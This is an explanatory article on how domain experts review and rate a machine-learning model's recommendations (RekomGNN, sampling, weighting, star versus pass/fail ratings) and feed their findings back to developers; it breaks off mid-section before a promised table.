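# Expert Review of Machine-Learning Recommendations: Ratings, Triage and Feedback into Model Development

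## What expert review of model recommendations is

Expert review of machine-learning recommendations is a way of improving a model. Knowledgeable people review the model's recommendations, mark the poor ones, look for what those have in common, and report what they find to the model's developers. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* uses the term "human evaluation" for the wider practice of having people judge the quality of a model's output, which is particularly useful when a task has no single right answer.

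In a hypothetical example of one review cycle, a company has several thousand datasets, and a model recommends some of them to each analyst. A reviewer who knows the company's sales data reads 40 recommendations and gives 12 of them one star out of five. She selects those 12 in a chart and sees that 9 come from the same old archive. She tells a developer, who finds that the archive's files have no dates and that the import software assigns them the current date, so sales figures from 2014 enter the model as new. The developer corrects the import and retrains the model, and the reviewer rates a new batch of recommendations.

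### The basic terms

A **recommendation** is an item that a model proposes for a particular user or case. In the invented company, the items are datasets; in other settings, they may be films or drugs that might treat a disease. The model usually gives each item a **score**, often a probability between 0 and 1, and the system shows the user the items with the highest scores. A high score means that the item fits the patterns in the model's data, but the analyst may still have no use for it. Reviewers look for cases where an item's score does not match its usefulness to the analyst.

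A **feature** is a property of an item, measured or computed, that the model takes as input, such as the age of a dataset or the number of people who opened it last month. **Pre-processing** is the cleaning, joining and transforming of raw records before the model receives them. The invented date error was in pre-processing, so a developer could have read all of the model's own code without finding it. This is a good reason to start from the bad results and work backwards.

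A **rating** is a reviewer's recorded judgement of one recommendation, such as one to five stars or pass/fail. A low rating can also serve as a **flag**, which signals that somebody should investigate. The reviewer may be a **domain expert**, who knows the subject but doesn't need to know machine learning, or a **developer**, the engineer or data scientist who builds and changes the model.

**Brushing** is a way to search for patterns on a screen. When the reviewer drags across part of one chart, such as the bars for low scores, the charts beside it highlight or filter to the same items. Richard Becker and William Cleveland introduced the technique in the 1980s. **Triage**, a term from emergency medicine, means sorting the flagged results by pattern, severity and likely cause so that the developers know what to investigate first. The nine archive datasets would form one group, and the developers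 would probably leave a dataset with a misspelt title until later.

Review, diagnosis, model change and renewed review form a **feedback loop** in the everyday sense. Machine-learning engineers also use the term for a less welcome effect, which Google defines as a model's predictions influencing the data that later train the same model or another one. For example, a film recommender shapes what people watch, and their viewing then shapes the next recommender. Expert review is distinct from this second kind of loop but can help detect it.

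### RekomGNN

*RekomGNN* (Brumar, Appleby and colleagues, 2023) describes a visual tool that brings most of these activities onto one screen. Large organisations store tables of figures, along with the dashboards, processing pipelines and workbooks (files of charts and calculations) that people make from them. An analyst compiling a monthly sales report has to search through all of this by trial and error, and can easily miss a colleague's workbook on the same subject. The researchers, from Tufts University and the data-analysis software company Tableau, worked with engineers who wanted a system that would recommend such material to the analyst.

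Their model works on a graph, a network of nodes joined by edges. Each node represents a person or a piece of content, such as a database or a workbook. Each edge represents a known relation between two nodes, such as a workbook drawing on a dataset or an analyst having created a workbook. The graph came from the engineers' test site and had 211,515 nodes and 459,150 edges. A graph neural network (GNN) learns from the pattern of edges and the features of the nodes together. Here the features included the type of content, the number of edges at a node, and the node's centrality, a measure of its prominence in the network.

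Training turns every node into a list of numbers, and link prediction uses the lists of two nodes to estimate the probability that an edge joins them. If the probability is high for an analyst and a workbook that have no edge between them, the system can recommend the workbook to the analyst. An engineer can also start from an open workbook instead of a person and look for other content that belongs with it.

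RekomGNN presents the results for one starting node at a time, in three panels:

- The data panel is a table with one recommendation per row. It gives the probability, the features, and the number of steps between the two nodes in the graph, and it has a column in which the reviewer awards stars. The reviewer can export the table, stars included, and continue the analysis in a programming language such as Python or R.
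- The recommendation overview panel has a histogram of probabilities for each of six types of node, and a scatter plot that sets probability against any feature the reviewer drags onto the horizontal axis. Brushing starts in these charts.
- The recommendation detail panel narrows the view to the five highest and five lowest recommendations of each type. Beside them a map places nodes close together if the model has given them similar lists of numbers.

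The screen does not show the graph, although most earlier tools for inspecting GNNs displayed it prominently. Brumar and colleagues found no evidence that a picture of the graph helped anyone judge a recommendation. Reviewers can read the distance between two nodes in the table, which is easier than counting steps through a drawing of 200,000 points.

The nine collaborators were four software engineers, four machine-learning engineers and one project manager. All had worked on search or recommendation for this kind of content, but none had used a GNN for it before. Brumar and colleagues met them every two weeks, and several parts of the tool came out of those meetings, including the way to record judgements, which became a star rating after two collaborators asked for numbers. The nine liked the final version, though combining information from several panels took some learning. Their approval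 is weak evidence of the tool's worth because they had helped design it, and the paper reports no measurement of whether the model improved. The paper is valuable as a detailed account of what a reviewer needs to see.

### Why the engineers needed ratings

Developers normally test a model against ground truth, which Google defines as reality, the thing that actually happened. If a model predicts whether a student will graduate within six years, developers can check after six years whether the student did. Workbook recommendations have very little ground truth. The graph shows which nodes already have an edge between them, and a sensible model should give those pairs high probabilities. But the recommendations most helpful to an analyst are among the pairs without an edge, and the graph provides no ground truth for those pairs.

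The 211,515 nodes form about 22.4 billion possible pairs, and the 459,150 edges join at most about one in 49,000 of them. Nobody has rejected the remaining pairs, and nobody has considered most of them.

Distance in the graph does not determine whether a recommendation is good either. Brumar and colleagues point out that two nodes many steps apart may belong to the same community of users, and two nodes with no path between them may share important features. One of their software engineers was most interested in these connections between distant items because they "would never pop up any other way". If the developers scored the model by how well its probabilities followed the existing edges, they would penalise it for finding the new connections they wanted.

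*Drug repurposing* is the search for new uses of existing drugs, and researchers often treat it as link prediction on a graph of drugs, proteins and diseases. *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* (2026) took the 14 top-ranked links between a drug and a disease that were absent from its training graph, which ended in 2022, and checked them against labels approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and the clinical literature. Six of the 14, or 43 per cent, were real treatments. A developer who counted every missing link as an error would have marked all six wrong. Fourteen predictions from the top of one list are too few to establish a general rate, but they show that a link's absence from the graph is poor evidence of a bad recommendation.

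Wrong guesses are harder to identify for workbooks than for drugs. A drug has a label and a body of trials that people can eventually check a guess against, but no authority will ever publish the correct list of workbooks for a sales analyst. Someone who understands the content has to look at the suggestion and form an opinion. The stars record that opinion, which makes them useful but also means that two competent reviewers may disagree.

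### Who does the reviewing

An "expert" can be a machine-learning engineer or the analyst who receives the recommendations, and the difference matters in practice. Brumar and colleagues built RekomGNN for machine-learning and software engineers. In their paper, an invented machine-learning engineer called Maya carries out two investigations with the tool and gives the star ratings. Eduardo, an invented analyst, would receive the recommendations. Maya may consult him, but typically once she has a reasonable solution to offer. Brumar and colleagues judged that a single tool for both was possible but second-best, because the two have different skills and expectations.

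In *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues (2024) write that RekomGNN aims to help domain experts, but their summary table correctly lists its target users as engineers. Review by domain experts is an extension of what RekomGNN does, and Habibi and colleagues are among those who propose it. In their scheme, medical specialists would check the model's explanation for a predicted drug and report an absurd one, such as one that includes an impossible chemical bond. AI specialists would then change the model. The scheme remains a proposal, and neither of the two prototype displays that Habibi and colleagues built lets the expert send anything back to the model.

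Domain experts can rate a model's output. For *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025), two life-science graduates scored explanations of ten predicted drug-disease links from 1 to 5, looking up references when needed. Their scores sometimes differed, but the two methods being compared came out in the same order on all ten. A developer can learn from such scores which method people prefer, but not what to change.

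At that point, somebody has to translate the domain expert's comment into a problem the developer can fix. The reviewer in the invented company might write "these figures are ancient", but the developer can act only on something like "the archive import replaces missing dates with today's". The two people may not share a vocabulary. According to *Towards Human-Guided, Data-Centric LLM Co-Pilots* (2025), people with and without technical training often use different terms for the same task. Piorkowski, Park and colleagues (2021) interviewed four members of AI teams at IBM for *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team*, and traced their communication problems to this mismatch of expertise. Most of the explaining fell to the developers. The paper also cites an earlier interview study by Hou and colleagues, in which subject experts and data scientists "speak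 a different language" and may need a third person as broker. The evidence from IBM is limited because it comes from only four people at one company and covers only the developers' side.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. One of the researchers spent twelve weeks inside the team. The developers could not judge teaching advice themselves, and the teaching consultants who could had no time to rate every answer. So the developers invited the consultants to workshops to improve a set of written criteria, which a second language model would then use to score the chatbot. The consultants kept judging the chatbot instead of the criteria. One recalled struggling to remember that "the LLM was evaluating the chatbot, and we were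 evaluating the criteria". The developers still drew criteria from the workshops, and used patterns in the resulting scores to adjust the chatbot's training and instructions. The consultants' feedback therefore did reach the chatbot, but through the developers' interpretation of what they meant.

Domain experts are still needed. *Tempo* (2025) covers four modelling projects. In three of them, domain experts and other stakeholders noticed that aspects of the model's specification (the choices about what it should predict and from which data) led to unwanted behaviour, even though the specifications may have been hard for them to read. *Tempo* concludes that tools should let such people criticise a model in terms they already know. An engineer like Maya can trace a bad result to a suspect feature without help, but she may not recognise that the result is bad.

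### Review for improvement and approval of decisions

In another kind of review, people decide whether a model's recommendation should take effect. A loan officer who confirms or overturns a model's advice on an application sees the case before the applicant gets an answer, and can stop a mistake. The reviewer of datasets sees a sample, often after the analysts have seen it too. If she gives a dataset one star, analysts can still see it, and her rating can only affect the next version of the model.

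Both activities are called "human in the loop". Google describes this as a loosely defined idiom and lists two meanings, one of which covers any system in which people help to shape, evaluate or refine a model's behaviour. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that this looseness does harm. They use the title word, modelled on "greenwashing", for language that makes a system seem safe by mentioning a human without explaining what the human can do. They accept that there is a real loop when a machine learns from people's feedback, but say that its purpose is not oversight. They advise anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" to ask whether the human takes part in the learning or in the decision.

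Wilson and colleagues are writing about systems that learn interactively from human feedback. Their point applies more strongly to a tool like RekomGNN, where the ratings go into a file and an engineer decides later what to do with them. Running a careful rating programme does not justify a company in telling its customers that a person checks each decision.

Evidence about one activity does not apply to the other, either. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, which is a reason for doubt about the loan officer but has little bearing on whether ratings help a developer find a faulty import.

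The same expert judgments can serve both live review and model development. For example, a month of a loan officer's refusals, with the reasons attached, would give developers a useful set of ratings. The officer must still have the power to refuse a recommendation when the lending decision is made.

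## Choosing the recommendations to review and the people to review them

Reviewers cannot read every recommendation a model produces, so someone has to choose a sample. The right sample depends on what the developers want to learn, and one that suits one aim may suit another badly. To discover what kinds of fault exist, developers want a sample with as many different faults as possible. To estimate how common the faults are, they need to know how likely each recommendation was to be selected, because they cannot generalize from the sample to the whole set without this information.

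### Ways to pick cases

Random sampling gives every recommendation the same chance of selection. It requires no theory about where the faults are, so it can turn up ones nobody expected. The share of faulty recommendations in the sample is also an unbiased estimate of their share in the whole set. However, according to *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), the estimate is imprecise when faults are rare. The reviewer may also read dozens of acceptable recommendations for each faulty one.

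Stratified sampling divides the recommendations into groups and draws some from each. RekomGNN cannot display every recommendation for a starting node, so it groups them by probability score and samples across the whole range, which ensures that the reviewer sees both high and low scores. Drawing again brings up new items. Brumar and colleagues preferred sampling to merging items into summary shapes, which can hide outliers, and accepted that a sample leaves out much of the data. Stratified sampling helps less if the groups have little to do with the errors. For example, grouping by score would not make a faulty import easier to find if it affected high and low scores equally, and grouping by source would work better.

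Another method, uncertainty sampling, picks the items with the least certain predictions, such as those with a score close to 0.5. Engineers often use it to choose training examples, since labelling a doubtful case seems likely to improve the model more than labelling an obvious one. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) examined it in a tool that sorts job applications for university hiring committees and suggests which CV to label next. The researchers ran simulations with 300 synthetic CVs, half of them relevant to the job. Of the 120 CVs that uncertainty sampling picked, only about 22 were relevant. To find 95 per cent of the relevant candidates, a committee would then have had to read 82 per cent of the pile, compared with 69 per cent after random labelling and 65 per cent with no labelling. The tool now rotates its suggestions across four score bands, drawing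 from the middle two twice as often as from the outer two.

The extra reading is a smaller problem for someone looking for faults than for a committee that must read every good application anyway. The lopsided selection is a problem for both, because uncertainty sampling picked only one CV from the best of the four quality tiers. But it was the only one of the four methods tested that missed no relevant candidate.

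A model can also be wrong with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of an image classifier that labels a white dog as a cat. Reviewing only low-confidence cases will miss such errors. The files from the invented archive could be errors of this kind, because if the model favours recent data, a false date gives a sales table from 2014 a high score. People may also find low-confidence cases hard to judge, and *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) recommends repeated labelling or referral to an expert if the labels on them may be unreliable.

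User complaints take little effort to collect and point to problems that bothered somebody. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar write in *AI Evals*, a hamel.dev guide to testing AI products, that the main limitation of complaints is that they miss the problems users don't report. An analyst who receives a useless dataset may simply ignore it.

Reviewers can also look up items for which they already know the right answer. In one of RekomGNN's scenarios, the engineer Maya looks for a workbook that she knows a particular analyst created. She finds that it has a low probability and gives it one star. None of that analyst's workbooks scored above 0.4, and Maya's cut-off was 0.5, so a list of recommendations would not have included it. This check is quick, but it works only when the reviewer already knows what to expect. A high probability would have proved little, because the graph already recorded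 that the analyst had created the workbook.

Husain and Shankar advise teams to begin with exploratory methods, move towards targeted ones as they learn where the faults are, and keep some random cases in every batch. The random cases may reveal new kinds of faults.

### Recommendations that users never saw

The recommendations that users received are a natural place to start, since the company has a record of them and reviewers can see their faults. Reviewing only these would miss good recommendations that the system withheld. In a tool meant to help analysts find each other's work, such omissions may do more harm than bad recommendations, because an analyst who never sees a colleague's workbook may spend a week rebuilding it.

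Usage records do not fill the gap, because an unopened dataset looks the same in the log whether nobody wanted it or nobody saw it. Researchers call this exposure bias, and *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) explains the term in much the same way. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) applies the idea to university e-books that no one has opened, and concludes that more usage data of the same kind would not show whether readers wanted them.

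Clicks on the items that users did see are hard to interpret as well. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) points out that a click rate in a recommender's log combines the effects of an item's appeal, its position in the list and which users saw it. One partial remedy is to insert randomly chosen items among the recommendations and record how users respond. Expert review of withheld items can answer some of the same questions without showing users random items.

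Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. Doctors may order a definitive test only for some patients, often because those patients already seem ill. Researchers then know only those patients' true condition, so their estimate of a diagnostic method's accuracy may be wrong. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the analysis of this bias to a 1983 paper and discusses it in connection with models that predict heart disease.

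Lawyers who search large document collections for evidence can check directly for what they missed by sampling the unreviewed documents and counting the relevant ones. The proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed set is called elusion. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reports that a sample of 2,399 is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. Even that margin can be too wide, because two per cent of a million unreviewed documents is 20,000. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) similarly argues that samples of this size, when used to estimate how many relevant documents a search has found, may expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

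### An invented example with 10,000 recommendations

The invented company can check its withheld recommendations in the same way. Suppose its model has scored 10,000 possible recommendations, each pairing an analyst with a dataset. The system shows the 2,000 with a score of 0.5 or more and withholds the other 8,000. The lead reviewer judges 100 randomly chosen items from each group. She finds that 20 of the 100 shown items are poor and that the system should have shown 10 of the 100 withheld ones.

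| Group | Recommendations | Reviewed | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shown | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 400 |
| Withheld | 8,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 800 |
| Both | 10,000 | 200 | 30 | 12% after weighting | 1,200 |

If the company simply divides the 30 errors by the 200 judgements, it gets a pooled error rate of 15 per cent. That is too high. Half the sample consists of shown items, which have the higher error rate, but they make up only a fifth of all the recommendations. Each shown item in the sample represents 20 recommendations, and each withheld item represents 80. The company should therefore weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the total:

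0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 4% + 8% = 12%

A larger sample would not correct the pooled figure. With 1,000 items from each group and the same error rates, it would still be 15 per cent. The weighting also shows that the withheld group contains twice as many errors as the shown group, even though a shown item is twice as likely to be wrong.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) use the same weighting in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* to estimate the accuracy of language models. They group a model's answers by its stated confidence, check a random sample from each group, and weight the results by group size. The models were often far too confident, but this does not bias the estimate, because the method uses stated confidence only to form the groups.

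They also compared ways to divide a fixed number of checks among groups. With 200 checks on one model's answers, the typical error in the accuracy estimate was 4.56 percentage points when every group received the same number, and 2.46 points when the numbers were proportional to group size. Equal division had put too many checks into nearly empty groups. In the invented company the typical errors would differ little, at about 2.5 and 2.3 points, because there are only two groups and neither is tiny. Equal division is the better choice for the company because it gives the reviewer 100 shown items to learn from instead of 40.

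The example is easier than many real cases. RekomGNN's graph contains more than 200,000 possible recommendations for a single analyst, and presumably almost all of them are irrelevant, so a random sample of 100 withheld items would probably include no good ones. A reviewer could instead sample just below the cut-off and look up items that she knows the analyst needs. She would find some wrongly withheld items that way, but she could not use them to estimate the total.

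### How many cases are enough to find a fault

If a fault affects 5 per cent of recommendations, a reviewer who reads 60 random recommendations has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance that none of the 60 has the fault is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent. For a fault that affects a proportion *p* of recommendations, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no example of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and a reviewer needs to read roughly 3/*p* recommendations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

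| Share of cases with the fault | Chance that 30 cases miss it | Chance that 60 miss it | Chance that 100 miss it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 4% | 0.2% | less than 0.01% |
| 5% | 21% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 55% | 30% | 13% |
| 1% | 74% | 55% | 37% |

Two separate random draws of 30 give the same protection as one draw of 60, which is a good reason to use RekomGNN's option to draw again.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the fault whenever it appears. They are also for seeing the fault just once, and she may dismiss a single example as a fluke. If a fault affects 5 per cent of recommendations, a sample of 60 contains three examples on average, but there is a 19 per cent chance that it contains one or none.

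A small sample with no errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts checked a language model's decisions about information from clinical-trial documents. They confirmed 35 of the 40 decisions in which the model had the least confidence, and all 24 decisions sampled at random from the rest. Using both methods was sensible, but if 5 per cent of the rest had been wrong, a random sample of 24 would still have had a 29 per cent chance of containing no errors.

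Husain and Shankar suggest that a person should annotate at least 30 varied cases before accepting any suggestions from an AI agent, and that the team should review about 100 in all, continuing for as long as new cases reveal new kinds of fault. The table applies only roughly to their 100 cases, because they come from a deliberately diverse pool. But it shows that a team can stop finding new kinds of fault while one that affects 1 per cent of cases remains undiscovered.

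Finding rare faults requires a targeted search. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a search for rare violations in records of AI agents at work. For each test suite, the researchers aimed to check 25 records that an automatic scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not, so that they could also learn what the scanner missed. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of how many the scanner caught had wide margins of error. Measuring whether a later change to the model has reduced the error rate can also take a much larger sample than discovering the fault did.

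### What experts notice and developers miss

A good sample is of little use if the reviewer can't recognise the faults in it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) compares how scientists and a developer labelled the errors of a system that answers questions about research papers. Two scientists on the research team wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on the answers. Each then labelled the errors in their own question-answer pairs, and a developer specialising in language processing labelled all 68 pairs.

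One question was about how engineers had tested an array of microphones before regular use. The system's answer covered a test in which 8 of 185 microphones had needed replacement. The developer noted that the answer lacked detail and crucial information. The scientist identified the missing information as the main initial test, from which the engineers had learned most about improving the array. The scientist labelled the answer incomplete and also recorded a chronological error, which the developer had missed. A team with only the developer's labels might have tried to make the answers longer, but the scientist's label for the chronological error would lead it to check how the system handles the order of events.

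The scientists and the developer used 49 different labels. Of these, 20 were common to both, 15 came only from the scientists, and 14 came only from the developer, who paid more attention to how the system extracted information and handled different formats. Some labels were positive, such as "accurate", so a label used by only one side was not necessarily a fault the other had missed. The research team then sorted the labels into 20 error patterns in seven categories, including incorrect answers, incomplete answers, invented details and failures to combine information from several papers.

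Ten more scientists helped validate the scheme. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers, commented freely on the answers, and then went through a checklist based on the scheme. All seven categories came up again in the free comments. Invented citation details had been common in the first part of the study, but only one of the ten set out to check the citations without prompting. Several others found such errors when prompted by the checklist. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists had limited time to check and may not have known that language models often invent citations, which a developer could have told them beforehand.

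The scientists had an unusual advantage because they were judging answers about their own papers. A sales expert judging a dataset she has never opened is in a weaker position. The study also had only one developer, and the ten additional scientists came through the internal networks of one NASA research centre. Its results are better evidence that experts and developers notice different things than of how much each group misses.

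Reviewers without subject knowledge can still find obvious faults. Husain and Shankar report doing so in specialised fields they did not know. In one case, a chatbot became confused when users sent several short messages in a row. Finer judgements are harder to delegate. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), people without subject expertise applied written criteria to pictures of objects such as a traditional Indian boat. They sometimes departed from what the person who wrote the criteria had meant, and they often disagreed on questions such as whether the boat was suitably long and narrow.

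### One lead expert or a panel

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one domain expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", to decide what counts as a good result. The expert listens to colleagues but makes the final decision. This prevents the team from stalling over disagreements and gives the developers one standard to work towards. They argue that if a team feels it needs five experts to judge a single interaction, its product's scope may be too broad. They accept that large organisations, or companies that work in several fields or cultures, may need more than one expert.

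*Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends that engineers and product managers review cases together at first, since engineers notice technical failures and product managers notice disappointed users. The lead expert then gradually takes over. All this is practical advice from people who teach the subject and have worked on such projects, and they describe it as "sharp opinions about what works in most cases".

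The case for a panel is that a single expert's tastes and blind spots would become the standard for the model, and the company would not see where other experts disagree. In the question-answering study, some scientists asked for full technical detail, while others called the same level of detail wordy. Some were pleased when the system reported that it couldn't answer, and others were frustrated. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) reports an average agreement score of only 0.48 between pairs of experts who judged answers to medical questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was much higher on sepsis than on immunology.

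In the invented company, the 12 per cent estimate depends on how strict the lead reviewer is. If a colleague disagreed with her about five of the shown items she called poor, the estimate would fall by one percentage point. Disagreement about five of the items she called wrongly withheld would lower it by four points, because each of those items represents 80 recommendations. A second opinion is therefore most useful on the withheld items.

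The main objection to a panel is that domain experts are expensive and slow to produce ratings (*Thomson*, 2026), and a panel of three needs three times as many judgements as a single expert. A panel of more than three people may add little. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which presents a test of whether language models can replace human raters, compared panels of three, five, seven and ten on six datasets and found that three were enough for stable results. That finding concerns the outcome of a statistical test, and a larger panel might still notice more kinds of fault.

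For the company's 200 items, a lead expert with some help seems the better choice. Several people should look for faults, because they will notice different ones, but the developers need one person to decide what the model should do. Colleagues should give their ratings before discussing them, so that the lead expert can see where their own judgments differ. She knows the sales data, but a random sample from the whole company will include personnel and warehouse datasets, and she should ask people who use those datasets for help with them.

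## What to ask the reviewer for: stars, pass or fail, corrections and notes

The invented company has 200 items to review and a lead expert to judge them, but it still has to decide what she should record about each one. Stars or a pass/fail verdict take seconds, while a written note may take a minute. A correction, in which she supplies the right answer, may take longer and requires her to know that answer. A developer can later reduce a detailed record to a simple one, but cannot recover her reasons from a number.

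### Stars in RekomGNN

Brumar and colleagues originally planned to have reviewers write notes, but two collaborators asked for numbers. Late in the design, the team concluded that reviews needed both scores and some written comments. One collaborator thought that qualitative data would help with later testing. However, the table pictured in the paper has a column for stars but none for notes.

Another collaborator wanted the annotations to distinguish results worth investigating from results that a person considers valid. In the paper's two scenarios with the engineer Maya, stars mark both kinds of result.

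In the first scenario, the one star Maya gives the analyst's own workbook means that the model gave a good match too low a probability. In the second, she looks at the five databases with the lowest scores for one user. None of them has a path to that user in the graph, while most of the top five are close by. She gives each of the bottom five one star as a reminder to make the model suggest a wider range of databases, without judging whether this user needs any of them.

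In both scenarios Maya wants the model to give higher scores. The reviewer in the invented company gave one star to 12 datasets that the system should not have shown, and she wants the model to score them lower. A developer who opens the exported file a month later sees one star in all three cases. If the developer trained the model to lower the score of every one-star item, the archive datasets would get lower scores as intended, but so would the workbook that Maya wanted to raise.

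Other ratings are just as hard to interpret. In the pictured table, one workbook has a probability of 0.39 and two stars. The rating could mean that the workbook is of little use and the low probability is about right, or that the workbook is useful and the probability is too low.

### Separate questions for separate judgements

The company can avoid this confusion by first asking whether the system should recommend this item to this user. The reviewer can answer without knowing the model's score. Software can then compare her answer with what the system did:

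| Reviewer's judgement | System showed the item | System withheld the item |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Correct | Score too low |
| Unsuitable | Score too high | Correct |

Maya's workbook belongs in the top right of this table and the archive datasets in the bottom left. The reviewer needs to comment on the score herself only when there is a problem the table doesn't show, such as an excellent dataset that scores just above the cut-off and is listed below ten mediocre ones.

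A reviewer can tell from a single case that the system made the wrong decision, but not that its probability was wrong. If 40 per cent of the items given a 0.4 probability of being suitable turn out to be suitable, the model's probabilities are accurate at that level, even though each suitable item looks like a mistake.

Severity needs its own question because errors of the same type can have very different consequences. A sales analyst who receives a dataset about warehouse shelving will probably ignore it, but 2014 sales figures labelled with today's date could end up in a forecast. A reviewer might give both datasets one star because both are unsuitable, and the rating would not show which error was more serious.

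The reviewer should also record how sure she is, because three stars can mean that a dataset is mediocre or that she could not judge it. If the lead expert marks her verdicts on personnel and warehouse datasets as unsure, the developers can ask a colleague instead of looking for a fault that may not exist.

Finally, the reviewer should write down why she reached her verdict. In their hamel.dev guide, Husain and Shankar recommend describing the problem and waiting to look for its cause until the team has decided which problems to fix. In their experience, reviewers then write better notes and get through more cases. A reviewer can write "these figures are ancient" and leave the developer to find the faulty import. They also advise reviewers to record problems that have nothing to do with the model. If a support chatbot tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link,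 the reviewer should note the missing link even if the chatbot has no way to fetch it.

At the start, they prefer open-ended notes to a detailed list of criteria, because reviewers checking each criterion can overlook problems outside the list. People's standards also change as they see more cases, which researchers call criteria drift. But the checklist in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues led several scientists to find invented citations that they had missed in their free comments. A reviewer can combine the two by writing her note first and going through any checklist afterwards. Someone will later have to group the notes, which takes more work than sorting star ratings.

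Maya's concern about diversity doesn't fit any of these questions because it is about the recommendations as a group. It should go in a separate comment on the whole list, so that no one mistakes it for a judgement of the five individual databases.

### The case for pass or fail

The suitability question has only two answers, pass or fail, and Husain and Shankar think teams rarely need more. A five-point scale has four boundaries to interpret, and reviewers draw the line between a 3 and a 4 in different places. They also tend to choose the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision. A pass-or-fail question requires a decision and avoids time spent debating a 3 versus a 4. The lead expert has to define only one boundary, for example that a dataset passes if the analyst could use it in current work.

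They suggest tracking gradual progress with several yes/no checks instead of a scale. A reviewer might record that an answer contained four of the five expected facts. For a dataset, the checks could be whether it covers the right subject and the right period, whether it is complete, and whether the analyst has permission to open it. If a later version of the model passes more of these checks, the developers can see which ones, whereas a rise in the average rating from 3.2 to 3.7 may not show what has improved for users.

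Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose yes/no checks for similar reasons in *VideoWeaver*, where they needed to diagnose what went wrong when AI agents made long videos from a single instruction. They argue that evaluators may interpret "slightly coherent", "moderately coherent" and "mostly coherent" differently, but can more reliably tell whether the sound obviously fails to match the picture. Even with yes/no questions, three people who independently labelled 200 cases were unanimous on only 67 per cent of the labels.

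### What scales and rankings add

For the final comparison between systems, Wei and colleagues switched to ranking. Annotators ranked nine videos made for the same request from best to worst, without knowing which system had made which. The best video received 8 points and the worst none. One early version of the system passed 55 per cent of the checks on the finished videos, and a later version that had learned from feedback passed 58 per cent. The human rankings separated the two much more clearly, with average scores of 2.96 and 5.23.

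An AI judge applied the yes/no checks, so this is not a clean test of two ways to question people. But Wei and colleagues suggest one reason the checks may have missed some of the improvement. The early version sometimes produced 30 seconds of video for a 60-second request. A shorter video has fewer places where a character's appearance or voice can change, so it can do well on consistency while leaving out half the story. Someone who compares two whole videos is likely to notice this. However, a ranking sets no minimum standard, because one video will come first even if all nine are useless.

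Scales can also make small improvements easier to detect. Husain and Shankar argue that scales require larger samples, but this is true only if reviewers use the levels very inconsistently. Suppose a new version of the invented company's model raises the average rating from 3.15 to 3.45 stars, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of a little under 1.2 stars, and raises the share of items with four or five stars from 40 to 50 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of significance, the company would need about 235 ratings of each version if it compared averages, and about 385 if it compared the share that passed. Pass/fail requires more ratings because it misses some of the improvement, such as when the new version recommends a nearly acceptable dataset instead of a useless one.

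Severity is easier to express on a scale too, though three levels, each with a description, are probably enough. Husain and Shankar suggest instead grouping the yes/no checks by seriousness and reporting one pass rate for faults that should block a release and another for tolerable ones. This works well if a given fault always does about the same harm. It works less well for a fault such as old sales figures, which could ruin a forecast but are what an analyst needs for a history of the company.

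There is less evidence on which scale to use. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), twelve graduate students each scored 150 items on every scale tested, and six language models scored items on the same scales. The students and the models agreed most closely on the 0-to-5 scale. This is useful to a team that wants a language model to do some of the scoring, but it has little bearing on the choice between stars and pass/fail, because raters could use fractions on every scale and so always had many values to choose from.

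### Does pass or fail make reviewers agree?

Merging five rating levels into two can never reduce raw agreement between reviewers. Two reviewers who both gave four stars still agree after the merger, and a four and a five, which used to count as a disagreement, now both count as passes. Supporters of pass/fail can point to studies in which raters agreed more often after researchers merged the levels, but the merger alone would almost inevitably produce some increase.

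A study on a different subject shows the size of the effect. Saleth, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough*, collected ratings of 1,300 short passages from parliamentary speeches and kept those from the 252 raters who passed an attention check. Each rater said how far a passage relied on evidence and how far on intuition, using two five-level scales from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The researchers then merged the two "agree" levels into one category and the other three into another. They measured agreement between raters as the share of a passage's raters who chose its most common answer.

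The last row of this table shows what would happen if five people ignored the passage and chose among the five levels at random:

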